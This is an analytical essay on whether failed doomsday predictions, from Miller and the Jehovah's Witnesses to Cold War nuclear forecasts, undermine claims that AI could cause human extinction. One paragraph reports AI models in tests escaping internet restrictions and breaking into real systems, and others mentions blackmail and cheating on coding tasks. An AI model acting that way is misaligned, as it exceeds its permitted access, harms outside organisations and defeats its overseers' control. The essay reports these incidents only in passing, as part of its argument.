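# Failed predictions of the end of the world as evidence about AI extinction

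## The argument that doom predictions always fail

People have predicted the end of the world for about two thousand years, at first on religious grounds and later because of nuclear war, overpopulation, exhausted resources and computer failure. The world has outlasted every predicted date so far. Critics of the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity often cite this record to argue that the idea is probably false too. The argument has reached the general press, where the Irish Times column *AI apocalypse?* (October 2026) describes "the end of the world is nigh" as one of humanity's oldest catch cries.

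Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. People have made many end-of-world predictions, and none has come true.
2. That record gives the base rate for new predictions of the same kind.
3. The claim that AI will cause human extinction is a prediction of that kind.
4. Nothing anyone knows about AI is strong enough to move the estimate far from the base rate.

If all four premises hold, extinction by AI is very unlikely. In premise 1, an end-of-world prediction is a claim that human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a divine end of history will happen by a stated or implied date.

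In conversation the argument is usually shorter. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, states it in one step: predictions of human extinction have never been correct, so new ones are dubious. Its author is worried about AI and wants to rebut the argument, but grants that it is a legitimate induction from a trend and can't be refuted by finding one false premise. The post objects instead that the induction is weak.

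### Base rates, reference classes and the outside view

Suppose a family wants to know whether the builders will finish their new kitchen by Christmas. They could take the inside view, which means estimating from the plans and delivery dates, or the outside view, which means estimating from how the firm's past kitchens went. If fourteen of the firm's last twenty kitchens ran late, the base rate of lateness is 70 percent, which is a sensible starting estimate of the chance that this one will be late too. The twenty kitchens are the reference class, the group of past cases that supplies the base rate. The outside view is often more accurate because plans leave out delays such as a burst pipe or a plumber's holiday.

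The difficulty is choosing the class. The family could count only winter jobs, only kitchens in old houses, or every building job in town, and each count would give a different number. *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who wrote in 1949 that a single event can belong to "many reference classes, from which different probabilities will result". Premises 2 and 3 both depend on such a choice.

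A LessWrong contributor writing as taw made an early outside-view argument against AI on 8 January 2010. It targeted both cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them later, and belief in the singularity, a point at which machine intelligence would transform the world. Taw argued that guesses from the details of a case are highly biased and that the record of similar cases is far more reliable. Beliefs in the coming of a new world, "be it good or evil", formed a huge class with a "consistent 0% success rate", taw wrote, as did beliefs in almost omnipotent beings. For predictions that rest on technology nobody is close to having, taw thought the success rate was tiny but perhaps above zero.

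taw offered readers three ways to respond. They could accept a very low probability for all these things, find a convincing reference class in which they come out likely, or show that the outside view breaks down for some kinds of question. taw chose the first. The class includes hopes as well as fears, so an AI paradise fares no better in it than an AI catastrophe. And the zero is a count of past successes, while the estimate that taw drew from it was only "very low". Readers disputed even the count, since the Industrial Revolution did bring a new world, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, answered that the outside view works only where past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other.

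### What the AI claim is

Yudkowsky also co-wrote the best-known statement of the claim that taw's argument would rule out. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they say this is not hyperbole. By artificial superintelligence they mean AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task" (quoted in the LessWrong post *Book Review*). They think companies could build it, partly by using AI to automate AI research, and that no law of physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones, as the legal and security outlet Lawfare summarizes their view. They argue that training does not let engineers choose a system's goals exactly, so a superintelligence would have goals its makers never intended and would kill everyone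 as a side effect of pursuing them. Engineers could not learn from this mistake, because their methods would have to work the first time they faced a system able to defeat humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can still prevent this by not building superintelligence.

Others who fear extinction give it a much smaller probability. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and accused it and his earlier employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's alignment research (the work of making AI systems behave as people want), publicly agreed with him. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He called the risk from existing models "low", according to the BBC report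 excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). He worries about later models that improve themselves.

An argument from failed predictions is much stronger against near-certainty of extinction than against a 10 percent estimate. If someone is certain that humanity will be extinct by 2036, they are proved wrong if people are alive in 2037. Hubinger, however, thinks survival is more likely than extinction. A reader might start out thinking that the true risk over the decade is equally likely to be 10 percent or zero. After ten years without extinction, that reader should still give the 10 percent figure a 47 percent chance of having been right.

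The political scientist John Mueller finds this exasperating. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), he remarks that if humanity is still here in ten years, the alarmists can announce that they were "90 percent right". That is a fair complaint about any single forecast of this type. But if survival barely counts against a forecast, critics cannot use survival to add that forecast to the list of failures in premise 1.

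### Severity and form

People in this debate often confuse three levels of disaster. Extinction means no humans are left. Collapse means people survive but no functioning civilisation does. Mass death means a large share of people die. Even a catastrophe that killed nine people in ten would leave about 800 million alive, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century.

People on both sides confuse different levels of catastrophe. In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that AI would stop people from going about life normally within a year at "maybe 20%". Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, sets that figure beside Hubinger's, but the two are estimates of different outcomes. Shlegeris was counting death, enslavement, release of bioweapons and outbreak of major wars, most of which humanity could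 survive.

The critics' lists have the same problem. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial answering Coxon, groups him with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who said in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death over the next ten years. Ehrlich predicted mass death, which on its own does not meet the definition of an end-of-world prediction. The editorial also cites President Jimmy Carter's 1977 warning that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade, which, as quoted, does not involve any deaths.

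Claims also differ in form, which determines what would count as failure. Ehrlich made a dated prediction, which could be judged once the period it named had ended. A conditional prediction, such as "a nuclear war would end civilisation", can't be tested until its condition is met. A scenario describes one way events could go. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, drew so much criticism for its title that the group added a note. It explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. Ben Landau-Taylor quotes the note in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). A scenario can be wrong in most of its details even if the danger it illustrates is real, but it can also make a vague fear seem more precise than the evidence justifies.

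A warning is a claim that harm will come unless people act. The same editorial quotes the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as saying in 2018 that climate change would wipe out humanity "unless we stop using fossil fuels" over the next five years. Read literally, the five years are a deadline for action and the harm has no date, so the claim is not shown to be false just because five years have passed, though it may well be false for other reasons.

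The claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional and has no date. Strictly, it is not yet an end-of-world prediction, so premise 3, as worded, fails for it. A critic could reasonably answer that a condition companies are racing to fulfil works much like a date. Wennerberg notes that in November 2026 the AI Futures Project expected an AI able to match the staff of an AI laboratory at research to arrive in 2027 on the current path. Anyone who accepts both that forecast and the book's argument is implicitly accepting a date in the near future.

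### Three strengths of the conclusion

Even critics who accept all the premises disagree about how much follows from them. Some think the record of failed predictions justifies dismissing the claim about AI extinction. Others think only that the claim starts from a low probability, or that the people who make it carry the burden of proof.

The Issues & Insights editorial clearly dismisses Coxon's warning. Its writers say they would be concerned if they had not already heard "countless predictions" from experts. Mueller takes a similar position. He reviews decades of forecasts, including the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's 1979 statement that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war, and concludes that as each threat subsided the alarmists "were left with AI". His second reason is that societies can restrain a dangerous invention once they decide to.

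*The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) is harsher in tone and harder to classify. Ben Recht, a computer scientist, calls the Bay Area's AI doomsayers a "millenarian death cult". Millenarianism is belief in an imminent, total transformation of the world, usually by divine action, and Recht traces a line from such groups through Ehrlich to *The Limits to Growth*, a study that used a computer model to forecast environmental collapse. But he also argues that AI scenarios are really "design documents", records of what technology companies want to build, and that people should be frightened by what the companies want. This objection doesn't depend on earlier predictions having failed. Neither does that of the technology critic Paris Marx, who, as Wennerberg reports, regards the apocalypse as a "science fictional storyline" that advertises the companies' products.

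Dismissal relies heavily on premise 4. To reject the AI claim unread, a critic has to know in advance that no argument for it could be good enough, and the record of other people's predictions about other dangers cannot establish that. The essayist Scott Alexander also objects that people have worried about things that did happen. The best defence of dismissal is practical, since nobody has time to examine every prophecy and ignoring all predictions of human extinction has done no harm so far. That rule is reasonable for a private person deciding what to read, but poor for a government or an AI company, which has the staff to examine the arguments and might get no chance to correct a wrong rejection.

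A low starting probability is easier to defend. This was taw's own position, and even *Memetic Judo #1* allows a first hypothesis based on the record of failed predictions, as long as the listener then examines the evidence. Evidence can change such an estimate quickly. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 and then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false should move to about 1 in 100.

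On the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* asks readers to allow at least a 1 percent chance that superintelligence arrives within five years. A commenter called fergusq replied on 9 January 2026 that the reasonable starting assumption is that it will not arrive soon, because any given decade, out of all possible decades, has only a very small chance of being the one in which it does. This conclusion resembles taw's, but fergusq's reference class is decades rather than failed beliefs. Counting decades treats the present one as typical, which is hard to defend when companies are spending heavily to build superintelligence and AI systems already do part of the research.

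Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the burden of proof is on Yudkowsky and Soares, whom they accuse of defending an "extreme thesis" on very weak evidence, by a method closer to theology than to science. They still say it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares's book by calling the two men religious leaders. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the AI systems people already use, and don't require seeing a hostile superintelligence before they will believe in one. They also argue that the bad behaviour the book cites, such as blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks, looks human rather than alien. Landau-Taylor, writing in Palladium, similarly tells readers to judge each case on its merits but to "hold out for a full argument".

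One reader of Barnett and colleagues replied that the worst behaviour might not appear until systems are very capable, so its absence today proves little. Hall has since reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into real systems during tests mistakenly left connected to the internet, and later blamed this partly on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Security specialists told Hall that these were recognisable security failures. The incidents are evidence that models will overstep their limits to complete a task, but they do not amount to evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

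The burden of proof depends on the claim. A claim that extinction is nearly certain needs an argument with no serious gaps, and Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for one. A claim that the chance is 10 percent needs much less support, because the person making it already accepts that the argument for extinction probably fails somewhere.

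## Religious predictions of the end of the world

The oldest predictions in the record behind premise 1 are religious. Christians made many of them, because the New Testament promises that Christ will return to judge humanity and some books of the Bible contain numbers that seem to date the event. Most churches discourage attempts to date it and cite Matthew's gospel, "of that day and hour knoweth no man". Believers who expect Christ at some unknown time have not made a prediction that can fail by a given date. The failed predictions come from the minority who set dates, and many of the best-known date-setters calculated them.

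### How to calculate a date

The older method dates the end of the world by adding 6,000 years to the year of creation. In Genesis, God makes the world in six days and rests on the seventh, and the second letter of Peter compares one day with a thousand years. Some early Christian writers therefore concluded that history would last 6,000 years and be followed by a thousand-year sabbath.

Predictions that the world would end 6,000 years after creation depended on the year of creation, which the Bible doesn't state. Scholars calculated it by adding up the ages of patriarchs and the reigns of kings, and their totals varied with the manuscripts they used. In the early third century, Hippolytus of Rome dated Christ's birth to about 5,500 years after creation, which put the end at roughly AD 500. A century later, Eusebius of Caesarea made it about 5,200 years, which moved the end to around 800.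 Bede's creation date of 3952 BC would give 2049, though Bede disapproved of such forecasts, and Archbishop James Ussher's 4004 BC gives 1997. Each of the four dates fell well after the lifetime of the scholar whose calculation it was based on.

The second method counts each prophetic day as a year. The books of Daniel and Revelation describe periods of 1,260, 1,335 and 2,300 days, and in Numbers and Ezekiel God appoints a day to stand for a year. Interpreters applied that rule to prophecy in general. *The Second Coming 1843*, a University of Virginia Library exhibit on apocalyptic books, calls it a common principle of biblical interpretation.

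The rule also appeared to have passed a test. Daniel speaks of seventy weeks leading up to the Messiah, or 490 days, which the rule reads as 490 years. Interpreters counted from 457 BC, and subtracting 457 from 490 gives AD 33, a traditional date for the crucifixion. But they already knew roughly which year they wanted to reach when they chose the starting year, so the match is much weaker evidence than a date announced in advance.

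### William Miller's sum

William Miller was a farmer and former army captain from Low Hampton, New York, who gave up deism in 1816 and spent two years reading the Bible verse by verse with a concordance. In *William Miller's Apology and Defence* (1845) he set out how he had arrived at his date. The main calculation had four steps:

1. Daniel 8:14 says that after 2,300 days "shall the sanctuary be cleansed". Miller took the sanctuary to be the earth, which fire would purify when Christ returned.
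2. Each day stands for a year, so the period is 2,300 years.
3. The period starts together with the seventy weeks, in 457 BC, when the Persian king Artaxerxes authorised the restoration of Jerusalem.
4. 2,300 minus 457 is 1843.

The last step contains a mistake. The calendar goes directly from 1 BC to AD 1, with no year zero, so the time from 457 BC to AD 1843 is 457 + 1,843 − 1 = 2,299 years. The 2,300 years therefore end in 1844. An article on the *seventh month movement*, the last phase of Miller's campaign, credits the correction to his colleagues Apollos Hale and Sylvester Bliss, among others.

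Miller trusted 1843 partly because two other calculations gave the same year. One counted 2,520 years from 677 BC, reading Daniel's "seven times" as seven years of 360 days, with a year for each day. The other counted 1,335 years from AD 508. The correction moves the calculations that start before Christ to 1844 but leaves the one that starts in 508 at 1843, so they no longer agree. Miller also wrote that he had picked the earliest starting dates from a range of a few years that chronologers allowed. With that much freedom in choosing each starting date, it isn't very surprising that three calculations gave the same year.

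Later date-setters did similar arithmetic from other starting points.

| Who | Starting point | Years counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Miller | Decree of Artaxerxes, 457 BC | 2,300, from Daniel's days | 1843, corrected to 1844 |
| Charles Taze Russell | Fall of Jerusalem, 606 BC, later changed to 607 BC | 2,520, from Daniel's "seven times" | 1914 |
| Joseph Rutherford | Israel's entry into Canaan, about 1575 BC | 3,500, or seventy jubilees of fifty years | 1925 |
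| Jehovah's Witnesses | Creation of Adam, 4026 BC | 6,000 | 1975 |
| Harold Camping | Noah's flood, 4990 BC | 7,000, from the seven days' warning given to Noah | 2011 |

Russell counted the same 2,520 years as Miller but got a date 71 years later because he started from a different disaster in Jewish history.

### The Millerites and 22 October 1844

Miller spent five years, from 1818 to 1823, looking for objections to his own conclusion, and did not lecture in public until 1833. The title page of his published lectures gave the date as "about the year 1843", and he told audiences that the date was right if he had made no mistake. By 1842 some of his colleagues were preaching the exact year and criticising him for adding that condition. That December he gave a range, from 21 March 1843 to 21 March 1844. He estimated that about 50,000 people in nearly a thousand places came to believe him,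 along with some 200 ministers.

When the predicted range of dates passed, many Millerites left the movement. Samuel Snow, a Millerite preacher, soon gave the rest a new date. His argument appears in LeRoy Froom's history *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4*. Snow started from the corrected year, 1844, and argued that Daniel's seventy weeks had begun and ended in autumn, so the longer period should end in autumn too. Ancient Israel cleansed its sanctuary once a year on the Day of Atonement, the tenth day of the seventh month. Snow reasoned that because Christ had died exactly when the Passover ritual required, he would return exactly on the Day of Atonement, which fell on 22 October by the calendar Snow used.

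Belief in the new date spread quickly from August, and some farmers left their crops unharvested. Miller had always said that nobody could know the day, and he did not accept the date until two or three weeks before it. By his own account, he changed his mind largely because so many others had accepted it, which he took as a sign that God was at work.

After 22 October, Miller admitted the error. When some followers claimed that the prophecy had come true invisibly, he answered that "to contend that we were not mistaken, is dishonest". He still thought the end was close and blamed the chronology. He was also more satisfied to have given a false warning than he would have been to stay silent while believing people were in danger.

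His defence includes the argument that at least one of the scholars who wrote against him had conceded each point in his system. One professor accepted the timing, give or take a few years, and others accepted a literal end of the world. This should have worried him, because his conclusion needed all of the points to be true together, and none of those critics had granted them all.

### The Bible Students and Jehovah's Witnesses

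Charles Taze Russell founded the Bible Students, the movement that became the Jehovah's Witnesses, in Pennsylvania in the 1870s. Conway Hall, a London centre for humanist talks, lists 1874, 1914, 1925, 1941 and 1975 among the movement's predicted dates. Russell wrote in 1889 that it was "an established truth" that the kingdoms of this world would end by 1914. He had a small following, perhaps tens of thousands. The outbreak of the First World War in the summer of 1914 looked for a while like confirmation. When human government continued, the movement reinterpreted 1914 as the year Christ had begun to reign invisibly in heaven. In the 1940s its leaders realigned their calculation to account for the lack of a year zero. They moved its starting point, the fall of Jerusalem, from 606 to 607 BC, which kept the end date at 1914. Historians date the fall of Jerusalem to 587 or 586 BC.

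Joseph Rutherford, Russell's successor, told the public in 1920 that "millions now living will never die". He wrote that people could confidently expect Abraham, Isaac and Jacob to return to life on earth in 1925. About 90,000 people attended the movement's annual memorial service in the spring of 1925. Rutherford later admitted to his colleagues that he had made an ass of himself.

The leaders of the Jehovah's Witnesses were more careful about 1975 than about earlier dates. From 1966 their publications said that 6,000 years of human history would end in autumn 1975. They suggested, but did not promise, that this would be a fitting time for Christ's thousand-year reign to begin. The movement had about two million active members by then, some of whom sold their homes to preach full-time, and a 1974 bulletin praised them. In 1976 the movement's magazine, *The Watchtower*, told disappointed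 readers that they had relied on wrong premises. The leaders accepted a share of the blame in 1980. Membership dipped in the late 1970s and then grew again.

George Chryssides, a scholar of new religions, thinks outsiders misread this history. In *How Prophecy Succeeds* he argues that most date changes came from new work on biblical chronology, that failed predictions played a smaller part, and that Jehovah's Witnesses use prophecy chiefly to find a divine plan in history. He grants that some predictions failed. His account may well describe how members see this history, but 1925 still counts as a failed prediction. His account does give reason for caution about counting 1975, which the leaders hinted at but never quite predicted.

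### Harold Camping and Joshua Mhlakela

Harold Camping ran Family Radio, a Christian broadcaster in Oakland, California. In 1992 he published the book *1994?*, which argued that Christ would probably return in September 1994. Only dozens of people gathered with him to wait.

Camping had no such doubts about 21 May 2011. He said that God would take the true believers up to heaven that day, an event known as the rapture, and that everyone else would suffer until the universe was destroyed on 21 October. Besides the flood calculation, he counted 722,500 days to that date from the crucifixion, which he dated to 1 April AD 33. That number is the square of 5 × 10 × 17, and he held that 5 stood for atonement, 10 for completeness and 17 for heaven. Family Radio and its supporters put up thousands of billboards, some with the words "the Bible guarantees it". Nobody knows how many people believed him.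 One retired New York transit worker spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements.

On 23 May, Camping said that the judgment had taken place spiritually and that the physical end would still come in October. After October, he stopped setting dates. In a March 2012 letter, he called his date-setting sinful and conceded that the critics who had quoted the verse about the day and hour were right.

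Joshua Mhlakela, a South African Christian, based his prediction on a vision rather than a calculation. In an online interview in 2025, he said that Jesus had appeared to him in 2018 and told him that the rapture would come on 23 and 24 September 2025. He said he was a billion per cent sure. The claim spread on TikTok, where other users pointed out that the dates fell on the Jewish new year. Reporters found a few people who had left jobs or sold possessions, but there is no reliable count of believers. When the rapture did not come, Mhlakela said the date belonged to the older Julian calendar, which runs 13 days behind the modern one. He moved the event to early October, but it did not happen then either.

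### What believers say when the date passes

The simplest response to a failed prediction is to recalculate the date, which produces a new prediction that can also fail. Snow recalculated in 1844, Camping after 1994 and Mhlakela within days.

Believers can protect a failed prediction by saying that it was fulfilled invisibly in heaven, where nobody can check. The morning after 22 October 1844, a Millerite named Hiram Edson concluded that the date was right and that the sanctuary in Daniel was in heaven, where Christ had just begun a new stage of his work. The Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members, grew out of this interpretation. Russell's successors reinterpreted 1914 in much the same way, and Camping defended his own prediction this way for five months in 2011.

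After a prediction fails, a few groups say that the disaster was real but that God or some other power called it off because the believers were faithful. This explanation treats the prediction as self-defeating, meaning that it failed because people acted on it. Some predictions do fail this way, but anyone who claims a reprieve needs evidence that the disaster was coming in the first place. The most famous claim of a reprieve in the literature came from a housewife near Chicago who had been expecting flying saucers.

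### *When Prophecy Fails*

Dorothy Martin believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote, a practice called automatic writing. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Her chief supporters were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian.

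Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. They expected that people who were deeply committed to a belief and had fellow believers around them would keep it when it failed and try harder to convert others, since each convert would ease the discomfort of having been wrong. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they reported that this had happened. No saucer came, and early on 21 December Martin wrote down a new message that the group had spread so much light that the flood was cancelled. The members, who had been avoiding reporters, began telephoning them. In 1957 Festinger published his theory of cognitive dissonance, the idea that people change their beliefs or behaviour to relieve the strain of holding conflicting beliefs. Many writers have since relied on the book to argue that failed prophecy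 makes believers more fervent.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, concluded from Festinger's newly opened papers and the UFO magazines of the time that the central claims of *When Prophecy Fails* are false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before December. Martin's messages had ordered her to "spread the news", Laughead had published the prophecy in a magazine in September, and Martin had quarrelled with the police over her approaches to high-school students. The book also treats similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, which the psychologists counted as part of a period of little recruiting. On 18 December she spent an hour and a half with an Air Force sergeant, which they presented as an example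 of vigorous recruiting.

The researchers also helped to cause the events they reported. The group revered one of them, Riecken, as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation, walked out, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up too much to stop believing, which the researchers took as support for their theory. Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin cheered up at once and wrote the message about the reprieve.

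The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected to be physically picked up, and she never defended the prophecy or the reprieve in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

### Do groups survive a failed prophecy?

Other researchers had already had trouble reproducing the result. Hardyck and Braden studied a Pentecostal group in 1962 and found no surge of recruiting after its predicted apocalypse didn't happen. Two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses found that they recruited less after a failed prediction. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) describes how members of a small Baha'i sect went into fallout shelters in 1980 to await a nuclear war that they thought would kill a third of humanity in an hour. An earlier paper by Balch's team reported that the sect lost members, conviction and enthusiasm because the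 prediction failed.

Scholars of new religions still believed that most groups survive a failed prophecy. J. Gordon Melton wrote in 1985 that "within religious groups, prophecy seldom fails", because a group's faith rests on much more than one date. Kelly disputes this in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025). Scholars mostly study groups that still exist, which makes survival look normal, and Kelly finds that even in the published cases the group most often ended. Of five groups that Melton presented as survivors, two had fallen apart immediately, one had lost many of its members, and the fate of another can't be checked. Groups that take their dates from a widely accepted authority such as the Bible do better than groups that rely on one person's visions. The Adventists, the Witnesses and Martin's circle all fit that pattern.

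Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, thinks Kelly goes too far. He told The Debrief, for *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that the focus on recruiting is narrow and that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after 1954. Kelly counts only belief in the prophecy itself, and notes that the Laugheads had believed in aliens before they met Martin. Gulyas also said that flaws in one study damage the theory of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly supposes. He is clearly right about this, since a theory can survive the loss of its most famous example. Some of Kelly's evidence can also be read the other way. Laughead told the same UFO magazine that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly treats this as backing down, but Laughead was also suggesting that the prophecy had been fulfilled invisibly, much as Edson did in 1844. Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally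 recanted.

There is strong archival evidence that Riecken shaped events, so the book does not reliably show how believers behave when left alone. It is less certain whether most groups collapse after a failed prediction, because short-lived groups leave few records. The rate of collapse also affects the number of failed predictions, since a group that dissolves after its first date contributes one, while a survivor such as the Witnesses can contribute several.

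### People who expect the end in their lifetime

Belief in a near end is much more common than membership of such groups. In March 2012 the polling company Ipsos asked 16,262 adults in 21 countries how far they agreed that "the world will come to an end during my lifetime" (*Mayan Prophecy*, 2012). Fourteen percent agreed, though only 4 percent agreed strongly (*One in Seven (14%) Global Citizens Believe End of the World is Coming*, 2012). Agreement ranged from 6 percent in France to 22 percent in Turkey and the United States.

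The poll took place during a scare about the Maya calendar, one of whose long cycles ended that December. One respondent in ten agreed that this marked the end of the world, and 8 percent said they had felt anxiety or fear about it. The scare doesn't explain why 14 percent expected the world to end in their lifetime, however. In Indonesia 19 percent expected this, but only 4 percent believed the Maya story. Ipsos did not ask what would cause the end, so some of the 14 percent may have been thinking of war or climate change. The company used online panels, which in countries such as China and Indonesia probably reached people who were richer and more urban than the general public.

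Everyone who agreed was making an end-of-world prediction by the definition used for premise 1, because a lifetime implies a date. Most of those predictions have not yet reached their date, and few will appear on a list.

### One method, tried many times

The calculated dates all assume that the Bible contains a timetable for the end, that a reader can find the right numbers and the right starting year, and that a day or a creation week converts into years at a fixed rate. If the first assumption is false, every date fails, however careful the work. Miller was patient, open about his reasoning and willing to admit a mistake, while Camping was none of these until the last year or so of his campaign, but their results were equally wrong. The repeated failures are very good evidence against the method, and anyone who now announces a date from the numbers in Daniel deserves almost no credence.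 It is less clear that the failures count as many independent trials, because a single false assumption would explain them all.

These people did not expect human extinction, either. Miller expected a renewed earth for the righteous, Rutherford promised that millions of people then living would never die, and Martin's followers expected a flying saucer to rescue them. They also chose their dates without using evidence about what kills species or brings down civilisations, so the failed predictions are very weak evidence about how often species die out or civilisations collapse.

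## Cold War predictions of nuclear war and human extinction

Secular forecasts of the end of the world became common after the First World War and were usually based on existing weapons. The bomber was the first weapon to cause wide alarm. In his speech *The bomber will always get through* (1932), Stanley Baldwin, then Lord President of the Council, told the House of Commons that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from being bombed. He reasoned that defenders would have to search hundreds of cubic miles of cloud and fog for each raid, while attackers could reach any town near an aerodrome within five minutes of the start of war. He said the next war would wipe out European civilisation, with air power doing more than anything else to destroy it.

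The next war began seven years later. Baldwin was right that air forces would bomb cities, but he overestimated the effect, and the collapse he had predicted did not happen. Radar, which British engineers first demonstrated in 1935, helped fighters find the bombers. He had also said that agreements not to use particular weapons would not help, yet neither side dropped poison gas on Europe's cities. Landau-Taylor estimates in Palladium that the war killed about 7 percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century, and that tanks, aircraft and other new weapons probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths.

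Clement Attlee, a future prime minister, predicted in the same debate that civilisation would be wiped out unless governments restrained air warfare. They did not restrain it, so the war also tested his prediction, which proved false.

Predictions about nuclear weapons often claim both that nuclear war will come by some date and that it would end humanity. Anyone can check whether the war came by that date, but it would take a nuclear war to test whether one would end humanity.

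### Forecasts with a deadline

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the best-known dated forecast in a 1950 essay, a version of which The Atlantic printed in March 1951. He wrote that, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life would end, most people would die and the survivors would return to barbarism, or a single government would unite the world and control all the major weapons.

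None of Russell's three outcomes had happened by the end of 2000, so the forecast failed. UnHerd (2021) also counts it as wrong and suggests ten possible reasons, including mutual deterrence, the expense of a full nuclear arsenal, and luck. Russell's exception for unforeseeable events does little to excuse the failure. The Soviet collapse of 1991 surprised nearly everyone, but by then the rival powers had spent four decades in an armed stand-off without fighting each other or merging, and a long stand-off was not hard to imagine in 1950. Observation selection does not fully excuse the failure either, because people living under a world government would have been there to see Russell proved right. He was very confident that one of the three outcomes would happen, but he never said how likely each was, so the forecast does not show that he was confident of extinction.

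His later prediction had no deadline, so the passage of time alone can't prove it false. In *The Last Essay*, from 1967, he imagined the deaths spreading from the great cities to the countryside and wrote that if the great powers kept to their policies, "some such end as this is inevitable".

The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow was even more definite. In December 1960 he told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that if the world did not restrict nuclear arms, some bombs would go off within ten years, which he called "not a risk but a certainty". With no agreement on testing and a spreading arms race, he said, China and several other states would have bombs within six years. He reasoned statistically that if enough states make enough weapons, accident, folly or madness will eventually set one off.

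Snow's deadline passed at the end of 1970 without a nuclear explosion in war or by accident. A 1963 treaty had met part of his condition for safety by banning tests in the air, in space and under water. But testing continued underground, the superpowers went on building weapons, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so most of the danger he described did arrive. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs also crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and in both crashes conventional explosives inside some of the bombs detonated without setting off a nuclear explosion. Snow was right to worry about accidents, but he had no good grounds for certainty that some bombs would go off within ten years. He also did not predict that those explosions would end the world.

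Many Americans were almost as pessimistic. Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble reported in Foreign Affairs in 1984 that 38 percent of Americans, and half of those under 30, thought an all-out nuclear war was likely within ten years. No such war had happened by 1994, so everyone who gave that answer was wrong, at least if "likely" means more likely than not.

Some warnings became more certain when other people repeated them. President Carter said in his farewell address of January 1981 that it "may only be a matter of time" before someone used nuclear weapons. Humphry (1982) quoted him as saying that it "is now only a matter of time". A critic who relied on Humphry's version would attribute to Carter a forecast he didn't make.

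### Forecasts with a number

Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, wrote to 132 specialists in weapons and security and received answers from 85 (Lugar 2005, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*). In one question, he asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" within ten years. The 79 answers to that question had an average of 29.2 percent and a median of 20 percent, and four people answered 100 percent.

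The ten years ended in 2015 without an attack, so the four who were certain of one were wrong, but the outcome is little evidence for or against an estimate of 20 percent. The average five-year estimate for a nuclear attack was 16.4 percent, so the experts on average thought an attack was much less likely than no attack. A post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) was therefore mistaken to say that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the survey's five-year estimates to be valid.

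Lugar also asked how many new countries would get nuclear weapons, and those answers are easier to score because they are counts. Of 77 experts, 69 expected at least two new nuclear states within ten years. Over twenty years, 60 of 63 expected at least two, and most expected between four and ten. The twenty years ended in 2025, and the only possible new nuclear state is North Korea, which announced in February 2005, around the time of the survey, that it had nuclear weapons, and tested one in 2006. Nearly all the experts had guessed too high. This is a reason to suspect, though not proof, that their estimates of an attack were too high as well. Efforts to stop the spread of weapons, which most of the experts wanted to expand, may explain part of the error.

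In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras criticises the survey on other grounds. The answers ran from 0 to 100 percent, with a standard deviation of about 26 points, so the average hides the lack of consensus. Lugar did not ask the experts for their reasoning or how sure they were, and few could have been expert in everything the question involved. Later writers have mostly cited the result uncritically, and sometimes inaccurately. One paper in a list of citations from Johns Hopkins APL (2024) gives 29.2 percent as the probability of a nuclear attack on the United States, although the question was about an attack anywhere in the world.

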